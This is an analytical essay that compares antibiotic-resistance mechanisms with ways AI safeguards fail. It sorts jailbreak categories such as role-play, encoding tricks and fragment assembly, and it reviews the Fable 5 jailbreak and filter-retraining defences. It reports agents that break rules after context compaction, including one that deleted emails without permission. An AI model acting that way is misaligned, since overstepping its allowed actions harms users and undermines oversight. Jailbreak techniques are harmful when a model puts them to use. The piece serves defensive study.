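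The loss can change what an agent does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted no emails in 100 sessions before compaction, but after compaction it deleted some without permission in 30 of the 100. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

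*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides the best evidence that models break rules after compaction because the summary omits them. Seven models never broke a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, while it was in their context, but broke it in 30% of trials after compaction. Chen also edited one model's summaries. That model broke the rules 60% of the time when the summary omitted them and never when Chen put them back. It also never broke them in a long text that had not been compacted, so length alone wasn't responsible.

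If the agent is the microbe, the rule is the drug and the context is the inside of the cell, then the causal step looks like efflux, because a repeated process has removed a rule that would still work if it were there. But a patient's drug keeps entering the bacterium while the pump removes it, which is why the concentration in the formula settles above zero. A rule usually enters the context only once, so nothing replaces it after a summary leaves it out.

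Compaction also removes old text whether or not anyone has asked for something harmful. That makes it more like the kidneys, which clear many drugs whether or not the bacteria are resistant. Doctors make up for this by repeating the dose. Similarly, when Chen's software restored the rules after every compaction, the models stopped breaking them.

The larger difficulty is that compaction can remove instructions from the context, but not refusal training from the weights or a filter from the developer's service. In Chen's tests, compaction increased violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, but by only 6 points for actions that models are usually trained to refuse, such as revealing private data. Compaction caused no increase when the rule was in a system message that the software preserved. No public case appears to show a continuing process that removes refusal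 training or a filter from where it acts, so efflux has no match among the known ways of defeating those two safeguards.

### A loose match for teaching

A teacher might reply that a comparison doesn't need to be exact to help a beginner. Students who hear that compaction is like a drug pump will remember that a safeguard can disappear during a task, and may correctly guess that repeating the rule will help.

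Students may also guess wrong if they reason from pumps. Some pumps export many unrelated drugs, so a student could expect compaction to weaken trained refusals as much as written rules. A pump is part of the bacterium it protects, so the student would probably blame the agent when a rule disappears. Chen found that the model that wrote the summary mattered more than the agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

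The loose version works less well for monitoring. A student who thinks of evidence as a drug would look for a way to increase the dose, but a developer can't increase the evidence about a user that way. A comparison with diagnosis is just as familiar to a beginner and suggests a better improvement, examining related exchanges together. For compaction, a teacher can use the body's clearance of a drug, which also explains why the rule needs repeating but doesn't imply that the microbe has become resistant.

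## Whether the four classes sort jailbreaks and help defenders

To help defenders, a classification should put different attacks in different classes, and each class should suggest what to repair. MLCommons's eight categories of single-prompt attack are a fair test of how well the four mechanisms separate attacks, because Maple and colleagues drew the categories from published attacks and practitioners' reports without microbiology in mind.

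### The eight categories sorted

In the table, the request is the microbe and refusal training is the drug. No published work makes these assignments, so the confidence column is a judgement of how well the evidence on each kind of attack supports putting it in its class.

| Category | Class against refusal training | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perturbations | target alteration | The request keeps its meaning but loses wording the model has learned to refuse | medium |
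| Transfer perturbations | target alteration or none | Some reword the request, but others add text and leave the request as it was | low |
| Encoding and Unicode tricks | target alteration | A model that can read the encoding may still not recognise the harm | medium |
| Wrappers and schemas | target alteration | Requests written as code weakened the harm signal in two small models | medium |
| Direct overrides | none; inactivation is nearest | The model refuses again once the override is gone | medium |
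| Role-play and templates | none; target protection is nearest | Four models registered most of the harm and answered anyway | high |
| Context framing | target alteration or none | The setting may hide the harm, or may work as role-play does | low |
| Fragment assembly | target alteration | No piece looks harmful alone, but the model has to combine them to answer | low |

Of the eight jailbreak categories, four fall under target alteration, two could be target alteration or fit no class, and two fit none. No category falls under inactivation, bypass or reduced accumulation. Role-play and templates, the most successful category in the MLCommons results, is one of the two that fit no class. The family that contains context framing and fragment assembly also includes prompts that a program refines by repeated search. Classifying those prompts requires examining what the search found.

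If we treat a separate filter as the drug, all eight jailbreak categories count as target alteration. A prompt can't change a hosted filter or stop the service from running it, so it succeeds only if the filter scores it too low. A filter that is a language model may be an exception, since a prompt might change how the filter evaluates it as well as evade detection. With every attack in the same class, the classification doesn't help a developer choose between repairs.

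The result is uneven partly because MLCommons leaves out retrained models and documents supplied from outside, which are the best matches for inactivation and bypass. The four classes would separate a wider range of attacks better. An uneven split also doesn't make the smaller classes useless, since β-lactamases dominate CARD's catalogue and the other resistance mechanisms are still useful categories.

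The four classes could also help find what a set of tests leaves out. Shvets (2026) built a grid to do this from 932 security studies, with four kinds of target along one side and six kinds of technique along the other. Three widely used tests, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered different cells and at most a quarter of the grid. No standard test covered attacks that disrupt a service or target a model's internals, although researchers have published such attacks. The four classes can do this crudely, since they make it obvious that a single-prompt benchmark doesn't test resistance to retraining. But one class, reduced accumulation, is empty because no known attack on refusal training or a filter belongs there, so a tester who mistook it for a gap in the tests would waste time trying to fill it.

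### A score on the benchmark requirements

The four classes meet two of MLCommons's six requirements. They sort attacks by mechanism, and they use a single criterion, which is the condition for the safeguard's success that failed. They don't meet the other four. They aren't limited to prompts, and they don't give each prompt a single class, because the same role-play prompt can be target alteration against a filter and have no class against refusal training. Three of the classes contain no prompt that anyone could run in a test, and the scheme has no class for role-play, a major family of attacks.

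The four classes meet two of the six requirements, which is an ordinary score. Of the eight earlier schemes that Maple and colleagues assessed, four met one requirement, three met two, and one met three. The four classes are meant to cover retraining as well as prompts, so they can't meet the requirement to cover only prompts.

A more serious problem for a benchmark, which the six scores don't cover, is that a microbial label may stop applying once a developer retrains the filter, even if the prompt hasn't changed. Maple and colleagues want categories to keep their meaning between releases, so that nobody has to relabel old prompts when new attacks appear. Nobody has tested whether two people working separately would assign the four classes the same way.

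### Remedies in medicine

Researchers have looked for a remedy for each mechanism of resistance. Manufacturers combine amoxicillin, a penicillin, with clavulanic acid, which disables many β-lactamases. Chemists developed ceftaroline, a β-lactam that can bind PBP2a, the extra enzyme that protects MRSA. Doctors prescribe sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim together to block two steps in making folate. Researchers have also spent decades seeking compounds that block efflux pumps, but no regulator appears to have approved one for use with an antibiotic. Many candidates were toxic at the doses needed to block the pumps.

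Even in medicine, knowing the class of resistance isn't enough to choose a treatment. Two bacteria that both inactivate amoxicillin may need different drugs, because clavulanic acid disables some of the enzymes responsible but not NDM. A bacterium with both Sul and Dfr enzymes can resist the folate combination even though it blocks two steps. Hospital laboratories therefore often grow the microbe with several drugs and report which ones stop it. A doctor can choose from that list without knowing the mechanism, which matters more to people designing new drugs.

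A developer can run the same kind of test on safeguards by trying an attack against each layer separately. SecureBio in effect did this when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the biological classifiers switched off. The test shows which layer failed. Assigning the attack to one of the four resistance classes helps a defender only if the class predicts the repair better than knowing which layer failed.

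### The Fable 5 episode

The best-documented repair of 2026 was to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on June 9 along with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which was for a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and, on June 12, imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them but couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

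By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This rerouting has no obvious parallel in medicine.

The original failure was probably target alteration, if the old classifier processed the request and scored it too low. Anthropic describes the technique only in outline, so outsiders can't be sure. Someone using that label would have predicted a redesigned filter, which is what Anthropic built, but so would anyone who knew only that the classifier had missed the request.

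The comparison with drugs gives defenders some reason to expect side effects, and the new classifier does flag more harmless coding requests. Outside tests of Fable 5 suggest that these side effects are concentrated in the subjects that the filters cover. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and still got the highest score recorded up to then, 53%. The testing company Vals AI let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5 refused. When it counted those refusals as failures instead, the overall score fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but the score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell far below its original 93.18%.

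Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later update that moved the biology filter in the other direction. It lets many more harmless requests through because the classifier has become better at telling them from dangerous ones. This is closer to a more selective drug than to a lower dose. A developer can't tell from either "target alteration" or "the classifier missed it" whether to make a filter stricter or more selective.

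### Classification by consequence

Neither description indicates how dangerous a jailbreak is, which was the urgent question in June. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. It also reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

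Soon after restoring access, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which classifies jailbreaks by their likely consequences. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

severity = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponization + discoverability.

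Capability gain measures how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, and breadth measures how many tasks the jailbreak works on. The other two scores measure how little effort an attack takes once someone has the technique, and how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

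A jailbreak's severity can therefore change while its mechanism stays the same. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Mechanism affects the score only when a jailbreak exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Staff may then raise the calculated level, but they may never lower it.

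### Retraining from a few examples

The Fable 5 repair resembles a method that Peng, Michael and colleagues tested on earlier models in *Rapid Response* (2024). They argued that developers who can't build a filter that resists every attack should watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block each kind that appears. They tested three models, including GPT-4o, each behind a filter that read only the request. The six kinds of attack included encoded requests, long inputs full of examples, and conversations that escalate over several messages.

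The defence could learn from only a few successful attacks of each kind. A language model turned these into 1,000 variants per kind, and the researchers retrained the filter on the variants and harmless requests. With one example of each kind, retraining cut the success rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for altered versions that the filter had not been trained on. A success rate of 50% would therefore fall to 0.2% for the new attacks and 3.2% for the altered versions. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests.

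The researchers also had a model write text-matching rules from the same examples. The rules worked well against the original kinds of attack but much less well against altered versions, as happened with the early spam rules. Generating more variants per example helped the retrained filter a great deal, while using a more capable model to generate them helped modestly.

These results fit the view that attacks on filters are target alteration, because a redesigned filter stopped them. They also suggest that this class is of little practical use for defending filters. The six kinds of attack affect a model in different ways, but one remedy worked against all of them, and nobody had to classify an attack before retraining the filter on it.

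The figures probably overstate how well the method would work in a real service. The models are old, and the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so no attacker was trying to beat the retrained filter. The method also assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, and a company that ignores reports of jailbreaks has no examples to learn from.

### Combinations of filters

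Two drugs work best together when microbes resist them for different reasons. If one bacterium in 100 million resists each drug, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only about one in 10 quadrillion resists both. A pump that exports both drugs makes that calculation worthless. For two filters, the corresponding formula is

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed.

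Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks. A developer should therefore choose filters that depend on different evidence.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025, check requests with one filter and answers with another. A request disguised well enough to pass the input filter may still produce an answer that the output filter catches. Anthropic trained both filters on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

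The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, appeared in early 2026 and includes a filter that reads the answer together with the conversation that produced it. An answer can look harmless by itself but be clearly harmful given what the user asked. To save computing power, a lightweight check screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute.

Drug combinations are a reasonable argument for using several filters, but computer security already had the same idea, called "defence in depth", a term Anthropic uses for Fable 5's safeguards. The design of the new filter is also easier to predict from the layer that failed than from the resistance class. A developer who knows that the output filter missed a harmful answer because it read only that answer can see that it needs to read the rest of the conversation. The label "target alteration" means only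 that the filter didn't recognise the harm, which could equally be a reason to retrain it on more answers.

### Whether to name the class or the layer

So once defenders know which layer failed, classifying a disguised request by resistance mechanism tells them nothing more. The same is true of open-weight models retrained to remove refusals. Calling that attack "inactivation" suggests the same defence as saying "the refusals are gone", which is to make refusals harder to remove. But the most durable defence so far has been to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text.

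The class also isn't needed for agents that lose written rules when software summarises their history. A developer who knows only that a rule is missing would put it back after each summary.

To defend against role-play jailbreaks, developers need more detail than either the class or the layer provides. They may know that refusal training failed but not whether the model failed to detect the harm or detected it and answered anyway, and these two failures need different training.

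Schemes made for language models can include this kind of information from the start. Damianakis and Psounis link each of their six classes of prompt injection to the model property it exploits and to a defence that targets it. Giarrusso and colleagues included their taxonomy in the instructions of a model that detects jailbreaks, and report that this helped. Nobody appears to have tried this with the four microbial mechanisms.

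Bypass is the only one of the four classes that helps defenders more than a list of layers does. When a model trained on filtered data answers from a document that the user supplies, there is no failed layer to identify. Classing this as bypass prompts a defender to ask what else could provide the same help. That question is useful even where bypass isn't quite the right label, as when an attacker switches to another model. It would have been useful in June 2026, when several less capable models could also find the flaws that Fable 5 had found.
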